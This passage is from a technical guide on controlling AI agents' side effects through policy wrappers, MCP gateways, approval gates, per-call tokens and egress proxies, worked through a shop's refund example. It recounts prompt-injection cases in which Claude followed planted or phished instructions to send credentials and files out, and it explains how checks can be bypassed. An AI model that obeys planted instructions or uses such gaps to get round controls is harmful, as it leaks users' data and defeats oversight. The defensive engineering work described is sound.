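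| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Note any refund without an approval |

The check before a tool runs covers a single call and its arguments, so it can provide the per-call authorization that Mellafe Zuvic found missing. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to people outside the company. One file links a rule about recipients to `pre_tool_call`. A Python program and a Node program load this file and submit the same email to an outside address, and the check denies both.

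Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists five verdicts on an action. "Allow" and "deny" have their usual meanings. "Warn" lets the action proceed but records a warning, and "escalate" sends it to an approver. "Transform" returns a changed version, for instance with a name removed, which the host must use instead of the original.

ACS keeps no memory between checks, so the host submits a snapshot for each one. The snapshot can include earlier tool calls, pending approvals and the sensitivity of data the agent has read, which lets a rule block a call that would have been harmless earlier. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may post meeting summaries to Slack, a workplace chat service, but should not do so after reading a confidential document. This rule works only if the host has recorded that the agent read the document, just as a daily limit on refunds works only if the host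 counts them.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* decides whether an action may proceed but leaves enforcement to the host. A host that ignores a denial, or requests the verdict after it has started the tool, gains no protection. If a check fails with an error, ACS returns a denial and marks it as a runtime error. An escalated action must not proceed if no approver is available.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a May draft for the toolkit's own rule engine, specifies that the engine denies an action when an unexpected error occurs. By default, however, it allows any action that no rule matches, and it allows every action if the operator has loaded no policy. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who installs the toolkit but forgets the policy files. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed" even though no rule applies to it.

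The draft is inconsistent about how to handle errors involving outside policy engines. Under one clause, an engine that reports an error is skipped, and if no other engine answers, the default applies, which may be to allow. Another clause requires a denial when there is an error communicating with an engine.

Other software that uses the toolkit has different settings. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an extension for another agent framework, denies a call that matches no rule, but a developer can choose to let calls proceed when the check itself crashes. An operator therefore has to test both cases, since a safe result in one doesn't guarantee a safe result in the other.

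ACS is still in public preview, and Microsoft warns that details may change. In the toolkit's published benchmark, evaluating a policy takes under 0.1 milliseconds per action, which would be negligible compared with a call to a language model. The benchmark doesn't measure how many harmful calls a policy stops.

### What the framework has to offer

A wrapper is binding only if, for every tool, the framework calls the wrapper before the tool starts, gives it the arguments the tool will receive, waits for the verdict, and drops the tool call if the verdict is deny.

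A callback that only observes does not meet these conditions. Frameworks offer callbacks so that developers can record what an agent does. The framework notifies the callback that a tool is starting, then runs the tool whatever the callback returns. Mellafe Zuvic found that LangChain's ordinary callbacks work this way and cannot reliably block a tool call. A shop that put its €100 refund limit in such a callback could log an excessive refund without stopping it.

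Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft specification for connecting a toolkit to ten frameworks and programming interfaces, shows how much the options for intercepting tool calls vary. LangChain's `wrap_tool_call` hook surrounds the tool and can refuse the call. CrewAI's hook runs before each tool call and applies to all agents in the same process. In AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which agents exchange messages, a handler can drop the message that contains the call. But if the AutoGen adapter cannot load the component that identifies tool calls, it skips its rules about tools and only scans the text.

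Two of the hooks are weaker. The recommended hook for the OpenAI Agents SDK checks only the tool's name before the tool runs. To scan the arguments as well, a developer can wrap the tool in a separate function. For smolagents, a framework from Hugging Face, Microsoft recommends a callback that runs after each step of the agent. By then, any refund issued in that step has already gone out, and the callback can at best prevent the next one. The older method, which Microsoft now discourages, replaced each tool's main function with a checked version and could refuse a call before it ran.

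If hooks are missing or weak, the operator can put the check inside the tool's own function so that it applies to every caller. This works only for tools whose code the operator can change. Attaching the check to an agent is easier to get wrong. In LangChain, for example, developers add the wrapper when they create an agent, so a sub-agent created without it could run its tools unchecked.

### Rules about tool names

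Many policies only list permitted and forbidden tools. These lists are easy to write and review, and they are useful when each tool does one thing, but they show much less about what an agent with a shell tool can do.

OpenClaw, an assistant that people can use through several chat channels, has a tool policy that filters tools by name. An operator who wants a read-only agent might forbid `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch` but leave `exec`, the shell tool, available. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that this "does not make shell commands read-only". It advises operators to forbid the tools that run commands as well, unless a sandbox or another barrier outside the tool policy prevents writes.

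According to OpenClaw, a person's approval of a shell command applies to the exact command, the folder, the environment settings and the contents of the files named in the command. If any of these change before the command runs, OpenClaw refuses it, which prevents an agent from getting approval for one script and running another. OpenClaw also refuses a command if it cannot reach anyone to approve it. The person approving a script still has to work out what it does.

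A list of allowed tools also does not restrict how an agent combines them. In Microsoft's example, a policy allows one tool to read a database and another to post chat messages. The agent can then read the customer list and post it in a public channel without either call breaking the policy. According to its limitations page, the toolkit does not connect the calls in such a sequence. ACS can, if the host labels the data when the agent reads it and includes the labels in later snapshots, but this leaves the hardest work to the host. If a model rewrote the data in its own words, the host would also have to keep the label on the new text.

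### Code that does not pass through the wrapper

A wrapper checks only the calls that the framework sends to it. It usually runs in the same process as the framework and some of the tools. Code in that process can contact a payment service directly if it can find the service's key. Microsoft describes its toolkit as "application-layer middleware" and recommends adding containers and network rules.

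Code in the same process may also be able to interfere with the check. Microsoft warns that a compromised agent could alter the session context that the verdict depends on, for example by resetting the count of earlier calls. For high-security deployments, it recommends evaluating the policy in a separate process or signing the context.

The toolkit can also compare a fingerprint of a tool's code with one recorded when the operator registered the tool. A mismatch suggests that someone has replaced or altered the code. In strict mode, the toolkit also blocks tools with no recorded fingerprint. The comparison can detect changes made after registration, but not unwanted behavior that was already in the code.

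### The verdict on the support ticket

A wrapper can control the refund, effect (a). It can enforce the account and the limit on every call, and it can return an ask verdict to hold the payment until the employee decides. This depends on the refund tool being the only route to the payment service.

A wrapper misses the usage report, effect (b), because the tool sends it after the wrapper has approved the call that saves a note. The tool's fingerprint matches because the reporting code was already in the tool when the shop registered it. The shop could block the tool completely, but nothing the wrapper detects would give the shop a reason to.

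The wrapper also cannot intercept the image program's update check, effect (c). Even if a strict rule limited the shell tool to a few known commands, allowing the one that shrinks photographs would let the program start and contact its server. The wrapper can prevent this only by blocking the program altogether.

The early email, effect (d), does pass through a wrapper as a tool call, but a rule that considers each call alone would allow it, because the email tool is permitted and the recipient is the customer. The shop needs a rule that connects the two branches, such as one that refuses any email about a refund claim until the employee's decision is on record. ACS can evaluate that rule if the host puts the decision in the snapshot. A rule that blocks emails only while an approval is pending would miss an email sent just before the refund branch requests approval.

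A wrapper cannot stop the onward transfer, effect (e), but it can limit what the second translation company receives. When the agent calls the hosted translation tool, the wrapper can block the ticket or remove the customer's name and address before sending it.

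## Gateways outside the framework

Other code in the same process can interfere with a wrapper's checks. A gateway is a separate process that tool calls or side effects must pass through before they take place. It keeps its own record of approvals, cancellations and earlier calls, which the agent cannot edit. One gateway can serve several frameworks, and it can hold back an action regardless of the order in which a framework runs its branches, which is why Khan proposed one for the approval failures he had measured.

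### A refund on its way through an MCP gateway

MCP makes a gateway fairly easy to insert, because tool calls already travel as messages between a client and a server. Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before the server runs it. To add one, an operator connects the client to the gateway and the gateway to the real servers. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a documented design for this. Suppose the shop has turned its refund tool into an MCP server and placed the toolkit in front of it. The €45 refund, effect (a), would take this path:

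1. **Identify the caller.** The toolkit gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls after violations. The gateway establishes that the call comes from the shop's support agent.
2. **Look up the tool.** The gateway finds the refund tool among those the shop has registered. The toolkit has already scanned the tool's description for hidden instructions and for a name that imitates another tool's.
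3. **Check the arguments.** The gateway applies the shop's rules about accounts and amounts, and allows the call, denies it or requires approval.
4. **Forward.** The gateway sends the call to the refund server, which contacts the payment service.
5. **Inspect the result.** The gateway checks the server's reply, for example for instructions aimed at the model, before it passes the reply to the agent.
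6. **Log.** The gateway records the attempt, the decision and the outcome. Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain.

An operator may not get all of these steps. Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit in April as seven separate packages and suggests that teams can start with the policy engine and add identity later. An operator that did so would at first lack the cryptographic identities in step 1.

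Installing the toolkit also doesn't necessarily create a gateway. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes how the toolkit attaches to the extension points of frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. In a May guide, Microsoft (2026) adds it to an agent as middleware that runs "in the same process". Installed this way, the toolkit is a wrapper and has the same weaknesses as other wrappers.

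Microsoft tested safety rules placed in the prompt, without any such check. Across 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, the policy violation rate was 26.67%, which is a good reason to move the check out of the model. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party overview, cites a rate of 0% for the toolkit's own policy engine. That figure is less informative, because a rule engine should refuse whatever its rules forbid, and the harder problem is an attack that the rules' author did not foresee.

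### How SoundGate admits a side effect

Khan's gate, SoundGate, has a narrower role. A short piece of code around each tool requests admission from SoundGate just before the side effect, and the tool acts only if SoundGate returns "release". SoundGate does not forward tool calls or judge their arguments.

Each request names a run and a key, and states whether the effect needs a person's approval. The run identifies the agent's current piece of work. The key identifies the effect within it and has to stay the same if the framework repeats the step. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

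1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the effect.
2. If SoundGate has already released this key in this run, refuse the effect as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this key in this run, refuse it again.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A decision arrives as a separate message, which the sender authenticates with a secret key. Approval releases the held effect, and rejection blocks it permanently. If someone cancels the run, SoundGate drops everything it was holding for that run and blocks anything a leftover thread submits later.

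The rules address the failures Khan found in the frameworks, where effects went ahead during a pause, happened twice or followed a cancellation. Protection against duplicates depends on how the operator chooses keys. The shop could use `refund:1182`, built from the order number, which stays the same when LangGraph runs the refund step again. If it used a new identifier that the framework generates for each attempt, SoundGate would treat the repeat as a new effect. Giving two different refunds the same key is an easier mistake to notice, because SoundGate refuses the second one and somebody complains.

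SoundGate checks for duplicates only within a run. If the customer writes again the next day and the shop starts a new run, SoundGate won't treat a second refund for order 1182 as a duplicate. The shop's policy or the payment service would have to catch it.

### The early email under SoundGate

Effect (d), the email that promises a refund before the employee has decided, shows what the hold does. Suppose the shop has connected its refund and email tools to SoundGate and marked both as needing approval.

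1. The refund branch submits `refund:1182`, and SoundGate holds it.
2. The correspondence branch keeps running, as it did before, and calls the email tool. The tool submits `email:1182`, and SoundGate holds that as well.
3. The framework returns control to the shop's application, which shows the employee the refund request.
4. The employee rejects the refund. The application sends a rejection for each key. No money moves, and the customer receives no promise.

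The shop has to mark both the refund and the email as needing approval. SoundGate releases any effect that doesn't need approval, even while another effect in the same run is waiting, so an unmarked email would go out immediately. The shop therefore has to recognize in advance that an email can promise a refund. If it marks the whole email tool, a simple "we have received your message" may also have to wait. Rejecting the refund doesn't reject the email, so the application has to send both decisions or cancel the run.

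Khan repeated his live runs with the consequential action behind SoundGate, and none of the 1,200 leaked an effect during the pause. He tested SoundGate on all six frameworks, and it blocked every failure he had measured in them. The code that requests admission took 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and he did not have to change any framework's source code. Finding every tool that needs this code in a large application would take longer.

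A gate could also interfere with legitimate work, so Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o, once with SoundGate and once without. SoundGate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. A script approved each change immediately, so the test excludes the time spent waiting for an employee's approval. Task scores differed in eight of the 20 pairs, with SoundGate scoring higher in some and lower in others. Khan attributes this to randomness in the models, which is plausible, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in scores from using SoundGate.

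### Speed and verification

In that test, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change and at most 3.3, while a whole task took more than half a minute. Khan also reports almost 12,000 admissions a second in durable mode, in which SoundGate writes each release to disk before replying so that a crash cannot erase the record. That rate required 128 clients sending requests at once, because SoundGate saves many requests in one disk write. A single client got 124 admissions a second and waited a median of 9.7 milliseconds for each. One support agent would run closer to the single-client rate, which is still fast enough for refunds.

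Khan formally verified a mathematical model of the states and rules of SoundGate's core. He used one tool to prove that the safety rules hold when requests are handled one at a time. A second tool searched every possible order of events for four runs with three keys each, covering almost 75 million states, and found no violation. Khan used a third tool to extend the proof to any number of runs and keys.

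The proofs do not cover the program that operators install. Khan tested that program against the model with 12 million random operations and found no difference in behavior. He also checked how it handles simultaneous requests in three small scenarios, and sent it 180,000 malformed messages, none of which produced a release. Before the proofs were complete, random testing exposed an error in an early version that could release the same effect twice if a program resubmitted a held effect without the approval mark. Operators still have to trust the network and storage software around the core, and their own code that asks for admission.

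### Making every effect pass the gate

All of SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, because it can't stop a tool that acts without requesting admission. Khan describes several ways to meet this condition and built an example of each.

| Method | What it relies on | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Code around each tool | Programmers' discipline | Any tool that somebody forgot |
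| A program that searches the source code for unprotected calls | Recognizing the calls in the code | Calls chosen at run time, and code inside third-party packages |
| A network namespace, an isolated network in which a process can reach only the gate | The Linux kernel | Effects through files, shared memory or other programs on the machine |
| A kernel filter that allows connections only to the gate's address | The Linux kernel | The same local effects |
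| Kernel rules for files and local communication | The Linux kernel | Any channel the operator leaves out of the rules |

The methods differ most in what happens after a mistake. If the shop relies on discipline and forgets to connect a tool to the gateway, the tool's effects still take place, perhaps unnoticed. If the kernel blocks all other connections, the forgotten tool stops working and somebody has to fix it. Khan ran the five Python frameworks in an isolated network, and the kernel blocked an unprotected tool's outside connection in each one.

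Real deployments are harder to isolate than these tests. Khan used scripted plans, so the agents never had to contact a language model. SoundGate also returns only a verdict and doesn't send the payment. If the refund tool can connect only to SoundGate, it cannot reach the payment service even after SoundGate releases the refund. The shop would need another program, outside the isolated network, to send the released refunds.

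### Authority for a single call

SoundGate controls when an effect may happen, but it does not check whether the agent should be allowed to request it. Agents often hold credentials that stay valid for a whole session. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces these with a token for each call. The token is a capability in Hardy's sense, but it authorizes an action instead of access to a file.

Their sample banking policy allows one payment per token, within 30 seconds. If the shop used the same settings for refunds, a call would go like this:

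1. The model's output proposes a refund and declares an intent from a fixed list, such as `send_payment`.
2. The policy engine checks the request. Among other conditions, the recipient's account must appear in a source that the shop trusts, such as its payment records. An account number that appears only in the ticket fails.
3. The policy engine issues a signed token that names the agent, action, resource, session, intent, expiry time and budget, meaning the number of calls it allows.
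4. The gateway checks the signature, the time and the remaining budget, and confirms that the agent, action and resource match. It then forwards the call to the MCP server.

An agent following a planted instruction therefore cannot save the token for later or use it to delete a customer's records. If the agent passes its authority to a sub-agent, the new token covers the same action and resource, and its budget and lifetime cannot exceed the original's. The declared intent is a weaker safeguard, because the model supplies it and could declare whichever permitted purpose fits. The token also does not include the recipient or the amount. The policy engine checks protected arguments before it issues the token, but the design then relies on the code between the agent and the gateway to send the same arguments.

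Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks in which an attacker plants text to make an agent do what the attacker wants. They used 949 attacks from AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks, and 1,054 from InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Loss on tasks without attacks |
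|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% and 8.6% | 74.1% and 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% and 0% | 73.0% and 65.4% | 5.9 points |

AgentCap greatly reduced successful attacks in all four settings, and each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. However, it also refuses some legitimate work, for instance when a call lacks a required earlier step. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o targeted only the text of the reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy did not protect.

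A shop should expect weaker results than these. Suresh and Gao finalized the AgentDojo policies before the tests, but they wrote them from descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, and a shop cannot read its customers' requests in advance. Both benchmarks date from 2024, so their attacks were not designed to get around AgentCap, and each result comes from a single run. Policies are also easy to get wrong. Two rules in Suresh and Gao's own customer-service policy conflicted and made the tool for deleting a customer unusable. Their checking program found the error.

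### Servers that confuse their callers

AgentCap ties each token to one agent and one session, but many MCP servers don't distinguish between callers. A server may log in to Slack once when it starts, keep the access token, and use it for every later call, whoever sends it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. An attacker who can reach the server can get it to use the token on their behalf without stealing it, and Slack receives a request with valid credentials.

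The researchers analyzed the code of 6,137 public MCP servers and tested unclear cases by running them. They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. That total covers more than servers that reuse one caller's authorization for another. Adding up the study's breakdown by category gives the following counts, in which a server can appear more than once:

| What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|
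| Performs no authorization at all | 1,279 |
| Authorizes once and reuses the result | 242 |
| Checks during calls, but only partially or against shared memory | 1,639 |

So the clearest cases of authorizing once and reusing the result are a small part of the total, though some servers in the last group may also let one caller benefit from another's login. The breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 in neither group. The automatic analysis also missed 8% to 10% of the authorization checks in a sample of 100 projects.

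The figures describe code, not exposed systems. A local server that only one agent can contact may be safe from outside callers even without authorization. But missing authorization is a real problem when a server accepts remote calls. Among 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server, and some of the developers confirmed the reports.

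Their remedy is to create a separate session for each connection, tie the login to that session and check it on every call. The sample code checks the name a client gives against a stored one. A real server would need stronger proof, because an attacker can copy a name.

A gateway can provide this proof if it identifies each agent and is the only program that can reach the server. It can also make the confusion worse if it doesn't check which agent is calling. For example, if the shop's support and marketing agents share such a gateway, and it logs in to the payment service once for both, the marketing agent can issue refunds too.

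### When the gateway fails

An operator who puts the check in a gateway has to trust that one additional program instead of each framework. Suresh and Gao assume that nobody can compromise AgentCap's policy engine, gateway or signing keys. With SoundGate, anyone who steals the secret key for decisions can approve any held effect.

The agent also cannot act while the gateway is down. Khan requires a tool to refuse an action if it cannot reach SoundGate, because otherwise any outage would let the agent bypass the check. When he killed the program and restarted it in durable mode, it still refused to release again an effect it had released before the crash. In a version with three linked copies, a new leader took over within 1.9 seconds after he killed the old one. That version relies on coordination software that the formal proofs don't cover.

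Attackers may try to stop the agent. AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each denied call and, by default, cuts the agent off after three denials in a row. This contains an agent that keeps following planted instructions, but a customer who can provoke those denials might be able to shut down the support desk's agent.

### The support ticket behind a gateway

A gateway can control the refund, effect (a). It can check the caller, the account and the amount, hold the payment for the employee, and refuse a repeat within the same run. The shop has to make sure no other program on the machine can use the key to the payment service.

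An MCP gateway doesn't stop the usage report, effect (b). The gateway forwards the call that saves a note, and the file-writing tool then contacts its developer directly. Inspecting the result wouldn't reveal the report, because the tool returns only a success message. The kernel methods in Khan's list would block the report if the shop applied them to the tool's process.

A gateway may be even less able to stop the image program's update check, effect (c). The shell tool came with the framework and is not an MCP server, so its calls don't pass through an MCP gateway unless the shop reroutes them. Even then, the gateway would receive only the command to shrink the photograph. Here too, blocking the program's connection requires the kernel.

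SoundGate stops the early email, effect (d), if the email tool requests admission and the shop has marked the email as needing approval. A wrapper, or a gateway that checks each call in isolation, would let the email through.

A gateway, like a wrapper, can limit the onward transfer, effect (e), only by blocking the ticket or trimming it before it leaves. Once the translation company has the text, the gateway receives only the English version and has no record of where else the text went.

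## Network proxies and credentials held outside the agent

The file-writing tool's usage report and the image program's update check both get past wrappers and gateways, but an egress proxy can catch them because they have to leave the shop's machine over the network. This proxy is a server that all of an agent's outgoing network traffic has to pass through, whichever program sends it. The operator sets it up around the framework without having to change the framework's code.

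### Removing the direct route

Many programs read a proxy's address from a setting and send their traffic there. But a program can ignore the setting and connect directly, so an operator who doesn't trust the code has to block all connections that bypass the proxy.

Freestyle, a company that hosts sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), documents one way to redirect the traffic. The sandbox's default route to the internet goes through a separate machine that sends web traffic to the proxy, so the sandbox needs no proxy settings. That machine blocks HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's protocol, so programs fall back to a version the proxy can read. It forwards all other traffic normally, so an operator who wants to prevent the agent from bypassing the proxy has to block that traffic.

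Cloudflare, which rents out computing on its large network, offers a stricter setting. When a developer turns off a container's internet access, the container can still look up domain names, but the only other traffic it can send is web traffic that a rule allows.

Name lookups need to be controlled because they can carry data. Before a program contacts a website, it asks a DNS server (the internet's directory of names) for the site's numerical address. If a program looks up `maria-lisbon.collector.example`, the query can travel to the DNS server of whoever owns `collector.example`. That owner then has a customer's name and city, even if the program never opens a connection to the site. Cloudflare's setting sends every lookup to Cloudflare's own DNS servers, so a program cannot contact an attacker's DNS server directly. The setting alone would not stop this leak if Cloudflare's servers passed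 on queries for any name.

Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a guide from another hosting company, describes how a careless rule can undo the protection. If a policy allows a range of IP addresses but no domain names, the sandbox can look up any domain name, and code can contact any address in the range directly, bypassing the host name checks.

Operators should test the barrier from inside the sandbox by checking for a reply from the destination, because an open connection does not prove that data got out. E2B, another sandbox host, explains that its firewall accepts a connection before deciding whether to allow the destination. A program can therefore report a successful connection when nothing has reached the destination.

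### What the proxy can read

Most web traffic is encrypted, but the name of the host usually travels in the clear at the start of the connection. A proxy can therefore check the destination without decrypting anything. To read more, it has to end the encrypted connection and open a new one:

1. The operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox, so that programs there accept the proxy's signature as proof of a website's identity.
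2. The refund tool opens a connection to the payment service. The proxy answers in the service's place, with a certificate that it has signed for the service's name.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the real payment service and forwards it.
5. The reply returns by the same path.

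Anyone who held the proxy's signing key could impersonate websites to the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes giving each sandbox its own short-lived certificate authority and keeping the authority's private key outside the sandbox. A stolen key would therefore not work against other sandboxes.

The more the proxy reads, the narrower the shop's rules can be:

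| What the proxy reads | Must it decrypt? | A rule for the shop | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host name | No | Allow the payment service | Any request to that service |
| Method and path, meaning the kind of request and the address within the site | Yes | Allow new refunds, refuse changes to the payout account | A refund to a stranger |
| Body | Yes | Refuse refunds above €100 or to an unknown account | A refund for a kettle that isn't broken |

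A program can also get around a check that covers only the host name by giving an approved name at the start of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If both sites share the same infrastructure, the request may reach the second site. Vercel says that many providers reject such requests but that its firewall doesn't prevent them by default. A developer can add a rule that makes the firewall decrypt the request and replace the inner name with the approved one.

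Products differ in what they can block without decryption. Vercel's firewall can block a host by name alone. Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to sandboxes on its Azure cloud, describes three levels of inspection, and only "Full" can block traffic by default or filter requests by method and path. "None" bypasses the proxy. "Partial", which an operator might choose to protect privacy, reads requests to selected hosts but cannot block traffic.

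Even full inspection of web traffic misses services that use other protocols. *Claw Patrol*, from the software company Deno, presents a proxy for third-party agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Deno wanted these agents to be able to read a production database but never delete a table. The database doesn't use the web's protocol, so a proxy that parses only web requests cannot distinguish reads from deletions. Claw Patrol parses database commands as well as web requests, and its rules can target specific commands or tables. It is alpha software built around Deno's own systems, so other operators may need to add protocols.

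### Adding the secret on the way out

A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a phishing email containing a prompt to run in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, checks on the model's behavior had nothing suspicious to detect. The transfer would have failed if a proxy had blocked the unknown address or if the credentials had been out of the agent's reach.

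The usual ways of giving an agent credentials have drawbacks, according to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026). An ordinary access token can leak from the sandbox. An identity token, which the agent exchanges for very short-lived access, is safer, but many services don't accept one. Cloudflare's alternative is credential injection, in which the agent sends its request without a secret and a proxy adds it. The proxy is a small program, an "outbound Worker", that runs on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it. The €45 refund would work like this:

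1. The shop stores the payment key with the outbound Worker and writes a rule for the payment service's host name.
2. The refund tool sends its request without a key.
3. The platform intercepts the request and passes it to the outbound Worker.
4. The host matches the rule, so the Worker adds the key to a copy of the request and forwards the copy.
5. The payment service accepts the key and issues the refund. The tool receives the reply but never the key.

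The shop can replace the key in one place, and the next request uses the new one. The Worker can also identify which sandbox sent a request, so the shop could give its support and marketing agents different keys. In Deno's version, the agent sends a placeholder such as `{{github_pat}}`, and the proxy swaps in the real token. This helps with programs that expect a key.

Injection keeps the agent from copying the key but not from using it. If the proxy's rule checks only the host, the proxy adds the key to every request from the sandbox to the payment service, even one from the image program. The proxy is then a confused deputy, because any program that sends a request can act with the shop's authority. The shop therefore still needs rules about paths, amounts and accounts. The agent can also obtain the key if the service repeats the request's headers in its reply.

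Vercel lets developers add the secret only to certain requests, such as those that send data to one path. It warns that other requests still reach the approved host, but without the secret. To block them, the developer has to add a final rule that rejects any request the earlier rules didn't match.

A control on the request's path can also act faster than a permission change. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, tested an insurance-claims agent on Microsoft's cloud. He withdrew the agent's permission to read a document store, then attempted a read every ten seconds. Six reads succeeded before the refusals began, after 60 seconds. This was a single run, but according to Microsoft's guide such changes can take up to ten minutes. Wiggers had also placed a gateway between the agent and the language model, with a list of agents to refuse. Adding an agent to that list cuts off its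 model calls, so it cannot choose new actions. This would not stop a tool that was already running, because the agent's reads of the document store did not pass through the gateway.

### A program with no network

Cloudflare also documents a design in which the program has no network connection. Its *Egress control* (March 2026 version) covers dynamic Workers, small isolated programs that another program creates while it runs, and which suit code that a model has just written. If the developer sets `globalOutbound` to `null`, any attempt to open a connection fails with an error.

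The program can then reach only the services that the developer passes in, which Cloudflare calls bindings. For the support agent, the shop could pass in one binding that looks up an order and another that requests a refund for that order. Code in the dynamic Worker could contact the payment service only through these bindings. A binding is close to a capability in Hardy's sense, but it has to be narrow. If it accepted any request to the payment service, removing network access would add little protection.

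Cloudflare calls this the most secure design, but it requires code written for bindings. Existing software often uses libraries written for normal web connections, so the developer can instead set `globalOutbound` to a gateway that receives every outgoing connection and can check it, add credentials or log it. A third-party framework is more likely to need the gateway.

Some agents need broad network access only at the start. In Cloudflare's example, a sandbox can contact GitHub and npm, two sources of software packages, while it installs what it needs. The developer then removes all web access without restarting the sandbox. An installation script could still upload data to GitHub before access is removed, so it makes sense to load customer data only afterwards.

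### Audit and enforced modes in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is a service for building and running agents. In September 2026, Microsoft released a preview of egress policies for hosted agents, whose code runs on Microsoft's infrastructure. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that needs a finance service and a vendor service. The policy allows those two host names and denies everything else. It is part of the agent's definition rather than a particular tool, so it is meant to catch a helper library that follows an unexpected link.

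The same policy can run in Audit mode, where the operator observes which destinations the agent contacts, or in Enforced mode, where Foundry denies those that the policy doesn't allow. Databricks' *Manage network policies for serverless egress control* describes an equivalent of Audit mode for its own data platform, a "dry-run" mode that logs violations without blocking them. In Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, operators also write their policies before they switch to enforcement.

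An audit is a good way to find out what a third-party framework does. The shop would see the file-writing tool's developer and the image program's update server among the destinations, but only after the usage report had been sent. The log also doesn't show which destinations are legitimate. If the shop approved everything the agent contacted during a trial week, it would approve the usage report too.

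The settings are easy to misread. Imam's sample file sets the default action to "Deny" but the egress mode to "Audit", so an unapproved request would still get through. The file also contains the word "Blocking", but that setting belongs to the surrounding content policy. A reviewer has to check the egress mode and then test a destination that should be blocked.

Such a test should cover both the agent's own traffic and its tool calls, because they leave Foundry by different routes. Microsoft says a hosted agent's traffic goes out directly through its virtual machine's network connection, while calls to tool servers pass through a separate proxy. Foundry's own platform connections remain open even under a policy that denies traffic by default.

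Forgetting to attach the policy is another risk. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent*, written before the egress rules existed, states that an agent runs without a guardrail if its definition omits the policy setting. The egress rules are part of the same kind of policy, so omitting it would presumably leave the agent's network access unrestricted.

Microsoft does not intend the preview for production use. Foundry also has a Microsoft-managed virtual network, which restricts agents' outgoing traffic at the network level without depending on a setting in each agent's definition.

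### An approved host and an attacker's account

A correct allow-list in enforced mode can still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, which is one of several ways in which Anthropic isolates its agents. A proxy lets that code contact only approved hosts. They include `api.anthropic.com`, because the product cannot work without Anthropic's own service. In May 2026, Anthropic described a flaw that an outside party had reported:

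1. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and sent them to Anthropic's file-storage service with the attacker's key.
3. The proxy found `api.anthropic.com` on its allow-list and let the request through.
4. Anthropic's service stored the files in the attacker's account.

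The proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule covered only the host, not whose account the request used. The same method could work with any approved service where an attacker can open an account, such as a code-hosting site or online storage. Vercel's documentation also warns that access to a domain can allow leaks unless the operator restricts the permissions or sessions that go with it.

Anthropic's fix is a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. It therefore rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code that gained full control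 of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

Anthropic now regards the allow-list as a "capability grant", having previously thought of it as a filter on destinations. Approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach through that domain, so even a short list can permit many actions. If the shop approves the payment service so that its agent can issue refunds, it may also have approved changing the payout account and reading other customers' payments.

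This is a strong reason to combine host names with narrower rules. The shop can restrict methods and paths, use a key with limited powers, and make sure requests reach only its own account. Credential injection can help keep requests to that account, but only if the proxy also removes credentials that arrive with the request. Cloudflare's sample code sets one header, replacing any existing value, so an attacker's key in a different header would pass through, and the service might accept it.

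The case is also evidence against writing a custom proxy without a good reason. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software held up across its products and that its custom allow-list proxy was the part that failed.

### The cost of reading encrypted traffic

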